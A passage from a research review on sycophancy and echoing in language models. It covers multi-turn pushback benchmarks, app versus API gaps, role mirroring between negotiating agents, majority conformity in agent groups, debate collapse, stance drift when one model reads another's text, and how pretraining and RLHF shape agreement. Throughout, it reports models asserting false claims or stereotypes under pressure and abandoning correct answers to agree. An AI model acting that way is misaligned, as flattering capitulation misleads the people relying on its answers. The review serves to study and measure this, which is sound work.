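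*FIGS* (2026) criticises SYCON Bench for measuring only persistence. The user never gives a valid reason to change position, so a model that ignored every argument could get a perfect score. The debate setting has another weakness as a test of echoing. The user disagrees without ever stating a view, so the model can give in to the disagreement but has no stated position to adopt.

Five turns are also too few to show when newer models give way. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns and adapted each message to the previous reply. They counted a model as giving way when it asserted the false claim or stereotype in its own voice, without qualification. They tested each model on 100 questions about false claims and 100 about stereotypes.

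| Model | False facts: gave way by turn 5 / turn 25 | Mean turn | Stereotypes: gave way by turn 5 / turn 25 | Mean turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% / 97% | 6.0 | 41% / 62% | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% / 92% | 7.8 | 30% / 55% | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% / 74% | 11.0 | 9% / 21% | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% / 65% | 14.7 | 0% / 20% | 22.6 |

Conversations in which the model never gave way count as 25 turns in the means, so the means understate how long the firmer models would hold their position. The false-fact results include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model failed to state the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample of 100.

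How the user argues matters, as well as the number of turns. DeepSeek gave way on 50% of the false facts within five turns with the adaptive simulated user, but on 20% with the fixed messages from SYCON Bench. A weaker reply followed 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% to 25.6% of messages of each other type. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's replies were already weakening.

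Tang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models at the moment they gave in. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question.

These tests show that users who persist can weaken a model's stated position, but they concern facts and stereotypes rather than party politics. The users also push in only one direction. A political version could have one user argue for a policy and another argue against it for the same number of turns, then compare the model's final positions.

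### Apps and programming interfaces

Most sycophancy researchers send prompts through a programming interface, which lets software contact the model directly, rather than through the apps that the public uses. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies relied mainly on such interfaces. Apps can add their own instructions, safety filters and memory, and may send a prompt to a different version of the model.

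Klem and Peters collected 57,000 replies from four models, using Reddit dilemmas from the ELEPHANT benchmark and starting a new conversation for each prompt. Their most useful measure of echoing uses 1,000 of the benchmark's paired stories and counts how often a model told both narrators that they were not at fault.

| Model | Programming interface | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
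| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

For three of the models, testing through the programming interface would have found roughly half as much of this behaviour as testing the app, but for DeepSeek it would have found nearly twice as much. The gaps barely changed across three rounds of app testing, so random variation between replies is unlikely to explain them.

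Klem and Peters could not identify which features of the apps caused the differences. They suggest that DeepSeek's reversal may partly reflect the value placed on social harmony in China, where the model was developed. But the same company provides both versions, so culture alone does not explain why they differ. The high rate through DeepSeek's programming interface may also reflect a general preference for the "not at fault" label. The models had to choose between two labels, so a model that favoured "not at fault" for any story would score the same as one that sided with each narrator.

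The study's other measures include softened criticism, which was more common in the app for all four models. These measures depend on a GPT-4o judge that matched human raters poorly. For example, on replies where two human raters agreed, they found that the model had accepted the user's framing in 30.1% of cases, while the judge found this in 51.8%.

An earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, which Klem and Peters summarise, measured overt praise in 20-turn conversations. GPT-4o scored higher through the API than in ChatGPT (1.98 against 1.66 on an intensity scale), while GPT-5 scored almost the same in both. No standard correction would therefore convert results from one kind of access to the other.

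The 38-participant study used only programming interfaces, and it built its stored profiles with a simple method that may differ from the ones commercial apps use. Its estimates could therefore be too high or too low for people who use those apps with memory on. Researchers could test this by giving app accounts opposite political histories and asking each account the same questions with memory on and off.

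## Experiments in which models answer other models

In the chatbot experiments, a model talks with a person, or a script playing one, whose opinion stays fixed. When both sides are models, either can change its opinion, and what one model writes becomes part of what the next one reads. Researchers have studied this in pairs of agents, in groups whose members see one another's opinions, and in relays, where one model writes a message and another reads it. These researchers decide what each agent is told at the start, unlike observers of Moltbook.

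### Pairs of agents and role mirroring

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between a customer agent and a seller agent. The customer agent had to book a hotel room, buy a car or order supplies on good terms, and the seller agent had to earn as much as it could. Each agent had private instructions and tools, and saw nothing of the other except its messages. The experiment paired 22 versions of the customer agent with three sellers, for a total of 66 configurations.

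The Salesforce team counted an agent as role mirroring when it wrote or acted as if it held its partner's role. In one hotel negotiation, the customer agent began to write like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the real hotel agent accepted. The team used GPT-4o to judge the completed conversations, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150.

Rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending mainly on the model behind the customer agent.

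| Customer agent's model | Conversations with role mirroring |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% to 73%, depending on the type of purchase |
| GPT-4o | 17% to 58%, depending on the type of purchase |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% to 13%, depending on the type of purchase |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-5 | 2% to 10%, depending on the type of purchase |

Letting the models reason before answering made little difference. The average rate was 37.7% without reasoning and 32.8% with it, and it stayed within 0.2 points of 32.8% whether the reasoning effort was low, medium or high. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its high rate even when clearer instructions stated that it represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue.

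Role mirroring began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that lasted about 9.6 turns. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the original instructions influence the agents less as a conversation grows longer. But the agents were also close to a deal by then. Confirming a booking is normally the seller's job, so a customer agent that tries to complete the purchase could start using the seller's phrases regardless of the conversation's length.

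The most effective remedy was to make each agent state its role in a separate field of every message, which reduced the rate to 9%. The team tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because Gemini 2.5 could not combine the required format with tool use. Since Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, the drop from about a third to 9% partly reflects the different mix of models.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is copying. Customer agents slipped out of role far more often than seller agents. Chatbots are trained to serve people, so a customer agent that starts offering options may be reverting to the behaviour it was trained for instead of imitating its partner. In all three kinds of purchase, the partner held the service role, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. Pairing a customer agent with a second buyer would help to distinguish them. All 66 configurations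 paired two agents, so the study has no comparison with human partners to support the team's description of role mirroring as specific to conversations between agents.

In both role mirroring and viewpoint echoing, the partner's messages seem to outweigh something the agent started with, but either can happen without the other. A customer agent that writes "we can include breakfast" has taken on the hotel's role but may still treat the room as overpriced. Another customer agent may stay in its role and come to accept the hotel's claim that the price is fair. Only the second agent has echoed a viewpoint, and the Salesforce judge would not have counted that case. A model's rate of role mirroring is therefore a poor guide to how it would answer a political post.

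### Groups that see only one another's opinions

Early simulations of agent groups resembled discussions. In 2024, Masaya Ohagi had groups of ChatGPT agents discuss set topics and found that they tended to polarize in echo chambers, where agents mostly hear from others who share their view. But it is hard to tell from a discussion whether an agent is responding to the arguments, its assigned persona or the number of agents on each side.

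De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, isolated the effect of how many agents held each opinion. Each of 50 agents, all running on the same model, supported one of two opinions, such as "globalism" or "nationalism". At every step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of the other 49 under random names, and asked the agent which opinion it wanted to support. The agents gave no reasons and had no memory, even of their own previous opinion.

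Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that m runs from −1 (everyone supports B) to +1 (everyone supports A). Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose A fitted one rule well in almost all cases:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias, which is positive if it favours A. The function tanh rises from −1 to +1, so P rises from near 0 to near 1 as support for A grows. On the logit scale the rule is a straight line, logit(P) = 2βm + 2βh. The line behind the Pander Score has the same form, but it uses the user's confidence instead of the size of the majority.

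Take a model with β = 2 and h = 0.2 (values chosen for illustration).

| Other agents supporting B | m | Probability that the agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.0 | 99% |
| 50% | 0 | 69% |
| 60% | −0.2 | 50% |
| 80% | −0.6 | 17% |
| 100% | −1.0 | 4% |

This model prefers A when the others are evenly divided, but usually chooses B once 80% of them support it. A group of such agents settles where the share choosing A equals the share already supporting it, or m = tanh[β(m + h)]. In the example, a group can settle with about 99% or about 6% supporting A. The dividing line is near 28%. If fewer agents than that support A at the start, the group tends to move towards B and stay there, even though each agent prefers A when the others are evenly divided.

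A group can become stuck like this only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · arctanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. The share of opinion pairs that met the condition was more than 60% in Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% in GPT-5 mini. To check the prediction, De Marzo and colleagues randomly picked 20 pairs per model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the side that the model disfavoured. The formula correctly predicted on which pairs the groups would stay on that side and on which they would recover.

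Gemma 3 27B showed both outcomes. Evenly divided groups always came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but when 90% of members started out favouring "biological sex classification", virtually every group stayed with it. Between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups ended up favouring renewable energy whatever their initial split.

A temporary campaign could also have a lasting effect. The team added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, then removed them, and the group kept its new opinion. On energy, even 225 agents with a fixed opinion produced only a temporary change. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a few very active accounts could look like a majority.

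They call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose if it started evenly split. The opinion need not be harmful, since the pairs include cats and dogs, and pizza and pasta. The design probably also makes the agents look more conformist than they would be in ordinary use, because an agent that sees only a list of opinions, and is not told which one it last supported, has little to base its answer on except the list and its bias. The models also answered with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum.

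De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models followed the majority more closely, but studies cited in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found that larger models conform less. The kind of question may explain the difference. A larger model can more often answer a factual question correctly, which gives it a basis for disagreeing with the majority, but extra knowledge does not settle a question of preference, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

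### Debates between agents

In a multi-agent debate, agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and explanations, and then answer again. Developers hope the agents will correct each other's mistakes. Yao, Shang and colleagues (*Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, 2025) tested whether agents instead agree too readily. Two or three agents, running Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or a mixture of the two, debated for five rounds on multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MMLU-Pro (academic subjects).

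Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, is the share of questions on which the agents did not all end up with the right answer, counting only questions on which they disagreed at the start and at least one was right.

| Agents and benchmark | Accuracy of one agent | Accuracy after debate | Disagreement collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llamas, CommonsenseQA | 85.0% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Two Qwens, CommonsenseQA | 85.5% | 83.6% | 81.7% |
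| Three Qwens, CommonsenseQA | 85.5% | 85.6% | 43.4% |
| Two Qwens, MMLU-Pro | 66.5% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| Three Qwens, MMLU-Pro | 66.5% | 72.1% | 31.7% |

The 86.4% collapse rate can overstate how often agents gave in, because it also counts debates that end without agreement. For example, a debate counts as a collapse if one agent keeps its correct answer for all five rounds and the other keeps its wrong one. This also affects the comparison with judged debates, which cannot end in disagreement because the judge has to pick an answer. Adding a judge reduced the rate for two Qwens on CommonsenseQA from 81.7% to 41.3%.

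A second measure is how often an individual agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. In the CommonsenseQA debates, it correlated at 0.902 with a sycophancy score from GPT-5-mini. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents drop correct answers mostly through superficial agreement. But the two measures overlap, because the sycophancy score was based on whether agents changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning, and an agent that abandons a correct answer for its partner's wrong one is likely to fit that description.

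Their experiment with instructions gives more direct evidence. The team gave each agent one of eight levels of agreeableness, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker", and tried every combination. Two Qwen agents did worst on CommonsenseQA when both were peacemakers, but their accuracy varied only from 81.98% to 83.87%. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, for a Llama and a Qwen on MMLU-Pro. Agreeableness therefore affected the results, though much less than one might expect from the collapse rates. The best combinations often paired a more agreeable agent with a more stubborn one, since an agent that never yields cannot accept a correction.

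Other teams have also seen agents abandon correct answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that Wynn and colleagues found accuracy can fall during a debate even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. It also criticises earlier work for not controlling for the prompt itself. Besides its partner's opinion, an agent in a debate gets a second chance to answer and a longer prompt, either of which could change its answer. Replacing the partner's opinion with text of the same length that contains no opinion would show how much of the change is due to the partner.

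In debates about factual questions, unlike political ones, researchers can tell when an agent was right to change its mind. They cannot tell from the answer alone whether it changed because of its partner's position or explanation. De Marzo and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by leaving out explanations, but that makes their groups' interactions much less like a real exchange.

### Relaying a stance through a model

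Models also read and summarise text written by other models, as when one person drafts an email with a chatbot and the recipient summarises it with another. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sender's position is preserved in this process. They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. The model wrote a short argument expressing that stance. A second call to the same model, with no access to the first, read the argument and judged which stance it expressed.

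The results for each proposition form a table with five rows and five columns, which Liu and colleagues call a transition matrix. The entry T(i, j) is the probability that the second call chooses stance j when the first call was given stance i. If every stance survived, the five entries on the diagonal, T(i, i), would be 1 and all the others 0. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal entries:

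SPR = [T(1,1) + T(2,2) + T(3,3) + T(4,4) + T(5,5)] / 5.

The team then averaged this over 112 debate topics, with 100 trials for each stance on each topic. Random guessing would score 0.2. GPT-5.4's results were as follows.

| Stance given to the writer | Probability that the reader chose the same stance |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 |
| Agree | 0.147 |
| Neutral | 0.703 |
| Disagree | 0.136 |
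| Disagree strongly | 0.982 |
| Average (SPR) | 0.593 |

GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong positions but almost always lost moderate ones. The most common error in Liu and colleagues' breakdown, at 0.328 of the total probability, was a moderate stance read back as the strong stance on the same side. Only two of the five starting stances can produce this error, so its average rate for those two is 0.328 × 5 / 2 = 0.82, or about 82% of moderate positions. Someone who asks for a mildly supportive message could therefore appear to the reader to support the proposal strongly, although neither person chose to intensify anything.

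Liu and colleagues call this error "polarization", but it concerns the strength of one message and not the distance between two camps.

The other eight models scored between 0.438 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 0.686 (GPT-4.1). In all nine, moderate stances became strong more often than strong stances became moderate. If the models only had trouble telling moderate stances from strong ones, the two errors should be about equally common. Complete reversals were rare for GPT-5.4, at 0.018, but were the most common error for GPT-3.5 Turbo and for the small model Gemma 3n E4B.

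To find out whether the problem lay in the writing or the reading, the team had nine people read 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each stance. It compared the majority's reading with the stance GPT-5.4 had been assigned, and then with GPT-5.4's own reading.

When GPT-5.4 was assigned to argue for abandoning AI, people read all 20 of its arguments as disagreeing, so it had written the wrong position. When it was assigned to argue against, people recognised the disagreement as moderate but GPT-5.4 read it as strong, so the error came from the reading. People read five of the 20 neutral arguments as non-neutral, and GPT-5.4 read 13 that way. Writing and reading therefore both contributed to the errors, at least for this proposition. The proposition was unusual, however, because GPT-5.4 rarely reversed the assigned stance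 on other topics.

Individual human readers matched the human majority 74.3% of the time, compared with 47.2% for GPT-5.4. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because each person's own answer counted towards the majority. It still suggests that many of the arguments contained cues to their strength that GPT-5.4 missed.

Most remedies had little effect. GPT-4o mini scored 0.570, and neither examples, shuffled answer options, nor an instruction to check its own work raised its score above 0.589. GPT-5.4 reached 0.637 when told to check its work as an impartial reviewer would, and 0.775 when it also used medium reasoning. With that reasoning, its most common error was still reading moderate stances as strong, and it kept neutral positions neutral less often than without it.

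The drift in this experiment is not echoing, because the second call only interprets a text and does not reply to it. But the drift could distort measurements of echoing that depend on AI judges. Suppose that replies to a supporting message average +1 on the scale from −2 to +2, and replies to an opposing message average −1. A judge that interpreted both as strong would score the same replies +2 and −2, doubling the measured echo effect from 2 to 4.

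Drift could also accumulate as a message passes through several models. If each model preserved viewpoints at GPT-5.4's average rates, about a third of neutral messages would remain neutral through three relays (0.703³ = 0.35), while 99% of strongly supportive ones would remain strongly supportive. This estimate applies the same average rates to every topic, although actual rates vary by topic. Liu and colleagues propose studying longer chains in future work.

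### Whether models yield more to people or to other models

Two papers appear to address this question but compare other kinds of source. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave six older models two passages that implied different answers to a question, one from the user and one from a database. The models sided with the user more often, and in extreme cases the user's wrong passage misled them about three times as often as the database's. The database passages came from Wikipedia articles and carried no AI label, so the experiment compares the user with a reference source, not humans with AI as the title suggests.

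In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models and found the opposite preference. They asked trivia questions and added either "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" or "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]", with the same wrong answer in both. The verified source overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models. Most models followed the source more than the user, but OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed neither.

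Part of this gap may come from the wording, because "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified". When the team varied how strongly the source worded its claim, the most hedged version overturned the fewest answers in every open-weight model. But three models still showed gaps of 20 to 50 percentage points when the prompts quoted the same claim and differed only in calling the speaker "a verified expert source" or "the user". Those descriptions differ in credibility, and neither indicates whether the source is a person or an AI.

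Kumar and Chopra also identified, in three open-weight model families, one pattern of internal activity linked to a source's endorsement and another linked to a user's. Removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11. The effects on agreement with users were less distinct, and in OLMo-3.1 removing either pattern reduced it by about the same amount. Still, training a model not to defer to its user may leave its deference to other texts largely intact, so results from chatbots may not carry over to exchanges between agents.

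At least two experiments compare identical answers under human and AI labels. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, followed by the same wrong answer from seven other participants. They measured how often a model switched from the answer it gave alone to the wrong one. In the main comparison, the prompt described some participants as "AI assistants like you" and others as people. Other versions labelled participants by arbitrary colour, model family or safety credentials instead.

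| Label on the seven participants | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Human participants | 11.8% |
| Same colour group as the model | 16.4% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% |
| Same model family | 16.4% |
| Different model family (GPT) | 6.9% |
| Safety-aligned | 19.6% |
| Not safety-aligned | 6.2% |

The models followed AI participants 5.6 points more often than human ones. Labelling participants as AI raised conformity from 13.3% to 17.4%, a statistically significant increase, while labelling them as human lowered it to 11.8%, which was not a significant change. Arbitrary colours produced a larger gap of 12.2 points, so the models may have been following whichever group the prompt told them they belonged to. Soffer and colleagues suggest that the human label reduced conformity so little either because training may teach models to defer to people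 or because the models may assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced conformity to unlabelled participants from 13.3% to 6.7%. With reasoning, conformity did not differ significantly whether participants were labelled as human, labelled as AI or left unlabelled. Reasoning hardly reduced role mirroring, however. A model can recheck its answer to a factual question, but it has nothing comparable to recheck when it drifts out of a role.

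In Solomon Asch's studies of people in the 1950s, a single participant who gave the correct answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, however, a correct dissenter from the model's own group made almost no difference when the majority also came from that group, averaged over the colour, human-or-AI and model-family labels. A correct dissenter from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%, with the smallest increase for the human and AI labels. A person who corrects a majority of AI agents might therefore not make a model less likely to conform, and could even make it slightly more likely to, at least when the models answer without reasoning.

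In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) attributed the same answers to friends, human experts or other LLMs. Four models answered yes-or-no questions testing reading comprehension, general reasoning and moral judgement. The prompt stated that one, three, five or nine respondents had given the same answer, which was right half of the time. The table shows the share of questions on which the models chose the wrong answer after all nine respondents had given it. The last row shows the models' error rates when the prompt included no other answers.

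| Wrong answer credited to | Reading comprehension | General reasoning | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine human experts | 36.5% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| Nine other LLMs | 16.0% | 15.5% | 38.7% |
| Nobody (range across the four models) | 10–12% | 4–11% | 13–38% |

Human experts influenced the models much more than other LLMs did. On reading comprehension, nine LLMs raised the models' usual error rate by only about five points. Friends had about as much influence as LLMs, so the experts' advantage came from their expertise rather than from being human.

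The same study also set one person's answer against one LLM's. Models rarely changed their answers. When the person was an expert, 81% to 95% of the changes were towards the person and away from the LLM, compared with only 28% to 40% when the person was a friend.

These findings are compatible with the small advantage for AI participants that Soffer and colleagues found, because the human participants in that study had no stated expertise. Together, the two experiments suggest that models give more weight to how competent a source seems, and perhaps to whether it belongs to their own group, than to whether it is human. A safety credential also changed conformity more than the human and AI labels did (13.4 points compared with 5.6).

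Other kinds of judgement give mixed results. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), most of the models tested sent more money to people than to other agents in a trust game, though these models are now old. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to bet on the algorithm after seeing how both had performed. An algorithm need not be a language model, so the second result is only indirect evidence about exchanges between AI systems.

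Authorship labels can also change how models judge writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 models chose between literary passages written by people and by AI. They picked the AI passage 49.4% of the time without labels and 29.8% of the time with correct labels. This shows that a model can treat the same text differently when it is labeled as AI-written, though preferring a passage's style does not mean adopting its position.

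The effect of a label is separate from any effect of the writing. Earlier studies found that models may prefer text written by LLMs, and *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) offers a bias towards text explicitly labelled as human-written as a competing explanation. Reddit posts usually carry no label, so a model drafting a reply there could treat human and machine posts differently only because of differences in the text. The finding that Reddit replies lean about equally towards both kinds of thread therefore does not conflict with these label effects, even if the detector is accurate.

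None of these experiments used political posts. The models chose between fixed answers, and on most of the questions one answer was correct. Researchers could fill this gap with the paired posts and author labels suggested for Moltbook, and calculate

label effect = [s(+) − s(−)] with the AI label − [s(+) − s(−)] with the human label.

A positive result would mean that the model echoes AI authors more than human authors. The labels would need to imply equal expertise, since "an AI system" and "a Reddit user" differ in more than whether they are human. No published study appears to have run this test.

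## Why models take on the stance they read

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for echoing, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | How echoing arises | Main prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Replies in the training text often share the outlook of what they answer, and the model continues the pattern | Models echo before any training on human ratings |
| RLHF | Raters prefer answers that agree with the user, and training reinforces those answers | Echoing grows when the ratings favour agreement |
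| In-context updating | The model treats a claim in its prompt as evidence | The shift depends on how reliable the source seems, whoever it is |

All three could be true at once. For example, a model could learn from ordinary text to follow nearby claims, and RLHF could then strengthen that tendency.

### Echoing before RLHF

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next word in a huge body of text and produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model on examples of good answers. Preference training follows, using either RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If text prediction causes echoing, base models should already show it.

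Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers published a copy from each training stage. In one test, they described a user's background and beliefs to the model, then asked it to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. Choosing at random would match the user's position half the time.

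| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

Across this test and two others, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase in the table, 11.7 points in OLMo 3, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. None of the three explanations clearly predicts this increase.

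Human preferences may still have played a part. Models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so raters' preferences could have reached the new models through it. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each dataset activated an internal pattern linked to agreement. Fine-tuning and preference data had similar averages, and there were 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. But preferred answers activated the pattern more than rejected ones in all three models. Preference training relies on that difference, so counting examples probably understates its influence.

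Pretraining seems to explain following a claim in the prompt better than it explains giving in to an objection. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how far the model's own answer was ahead of the suggested one in log-odds (its lead), and how much of that lead the claim removed:

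push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim.

In every base model, a claim pushed the model towards the answer it named, and a professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable stranger's. A model switches to the suggested answer only if this push is at least as large as the lead its original answer had. Later training changed the size of these pushes but rarely their order, which stayed the same in 196 of 200 comparisons.

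Much of the shift in answers had little to do with agreement. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which answer is right, but it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. Text prediction explains this, because a word that has just appeared is more likely to appear again.

Objections had a different effect. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Every later version changed its answers more often than its base model at the same level of certainty. Preference training did not always cause this increase. Tülu 3 changed its answers most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after preference training, while OLMo 2 changed its answers more often after each stage. A reply to a political post is more like the first situation,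 because the stance is already in the prompt and the model has not already given an answer.

Post-training also made leads about two to twenty times as large. A chatbot can therefore change its answer less often than its base model even if claims influence both equally.

The kind of text in pretraining may matter too. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 versions of models from 30 lines of development. They wrote a moral verdict into each conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user express the opposite opinion. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to reverse the verdict than a neutral message did. The developers then added instruction data, which contains requests and answers, and the figure rose to 59 points within 2,000 training steps. But Apertus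 8B's pretraining data also included some instruction-style text, and that model's figure varied between 8 and 26 points during pretraining without a sustained trend. The base model was at 10 points, and supervised fine-tuning raised that to 27.

Later training had more influence over which questions a model yielded on. For Tülu 3 8B, knowing how the model behaved after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which questions the final version would yield on. Knowing how a differently trained model with the same base behaved removed only 19%. Early training can therefore give a model a general tendency to yield, while later stages determine which questions it yields on.

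### How RLHF can amplify agreement

The RLHF explanation draws heavily on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which tested which of 23 features predicted people's preferences between pairs of answers. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. *From Preference Data to Personalization* re-examined this in three datasets and found a weaker pattern. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

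Even a mild preference can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why, starting with the reward model, a program that learns to score answers from people's comparisons. In the usual version, the probability that raters prefer answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

where r is the score, or reward. An advantage of 0.5 means that raters prefer an answer about 62% of the time.

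The language model then learns to write answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If λ is the weight of that penalty, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/λ).

Suppose that agreeing and disagreeing answers start out equally likely, every agreeing answer has a reward advantage of 0.5, and λ is 0.25. The odds of agreement become

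1 × e^(0.5/0.25) = e² ≈ 7.4,

which is a probability of 7.4/8.4, or about 88%. Raters who preferred agreement 62% of the time have produced a model that agrees 88% of the time. Other values give very different results.

| Agreement before training | Reward advantage of agreeing | Penalty weight λ | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 88% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 62% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 60% |
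| 5% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.25 | 12% |

Real answers vary in quality, so agreeing answers do not all have the same reward. In general, training increases agreement if the average of e^(r/λ) is higher among agreeing answers than among disagreeing ones. When the penalty is heavy and training changes the model only slightly, this amounts to comparing average rewards. When the penalty is light, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if disagreeing answers have a higher average reward.

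The reward gap comes from raters' comparisons of agreeing and disagreeing answers. If the reward model can represent raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward whenever the log-odds that raters prefer them are positive on average. Being preferred in most comparisons is not enough, because a few very strong preferences for disagreeing answers can outweigh many slight preferences for agreeing ones.

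Raters' preferences can produce echoing only if raters prefer answers that agree with the post, whichever side it takes. Raters who liked plastics bans would make replies to both supporters and opponents more favourable to a ban, which changes the lean. In the example above, raters who preferred whichever answer matched the post would make 88% of replies to supporters favourable to a ban, but only 12% of replies to opponents.

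To find out how common such reward gaps are, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia collected factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they generated several new answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

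The last result is close to what the selection rule alone would produce. The share of prompts is more informative. The reward favoured correcting the user on most of these prompts, which helps explain why preference training does not always increase sycophancy.

### When it is reasonable to follow a claim

A claim can be useful evidence if the person making it is usually right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model is 90% confident in A, and a source endorses B. If the source is right with probability q and its errors are unrelated to the model's, Bayes' rule gives

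new odds of A = old odds of A × (1 − q)/q.

| Source's accuracy | Confidence in A after the source endorses B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 95% | 32% |

The model should ignore the first source, become less confident after the second, and switch to B after the third. If it switches after the first, it is updating too much.

In an October 2026 test of in-context updating, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that four leading models adopted a source's wrong answer more often when the source's stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's.

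The team also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. In some prompts, the team told the models that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. In both cases, it told them that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both conditions, which suggests that the models were not adjusting their answers for whoever would read them. RLHF could still be a cause, because it may create a habit of agreement that doesn't depend on who reads the answer.

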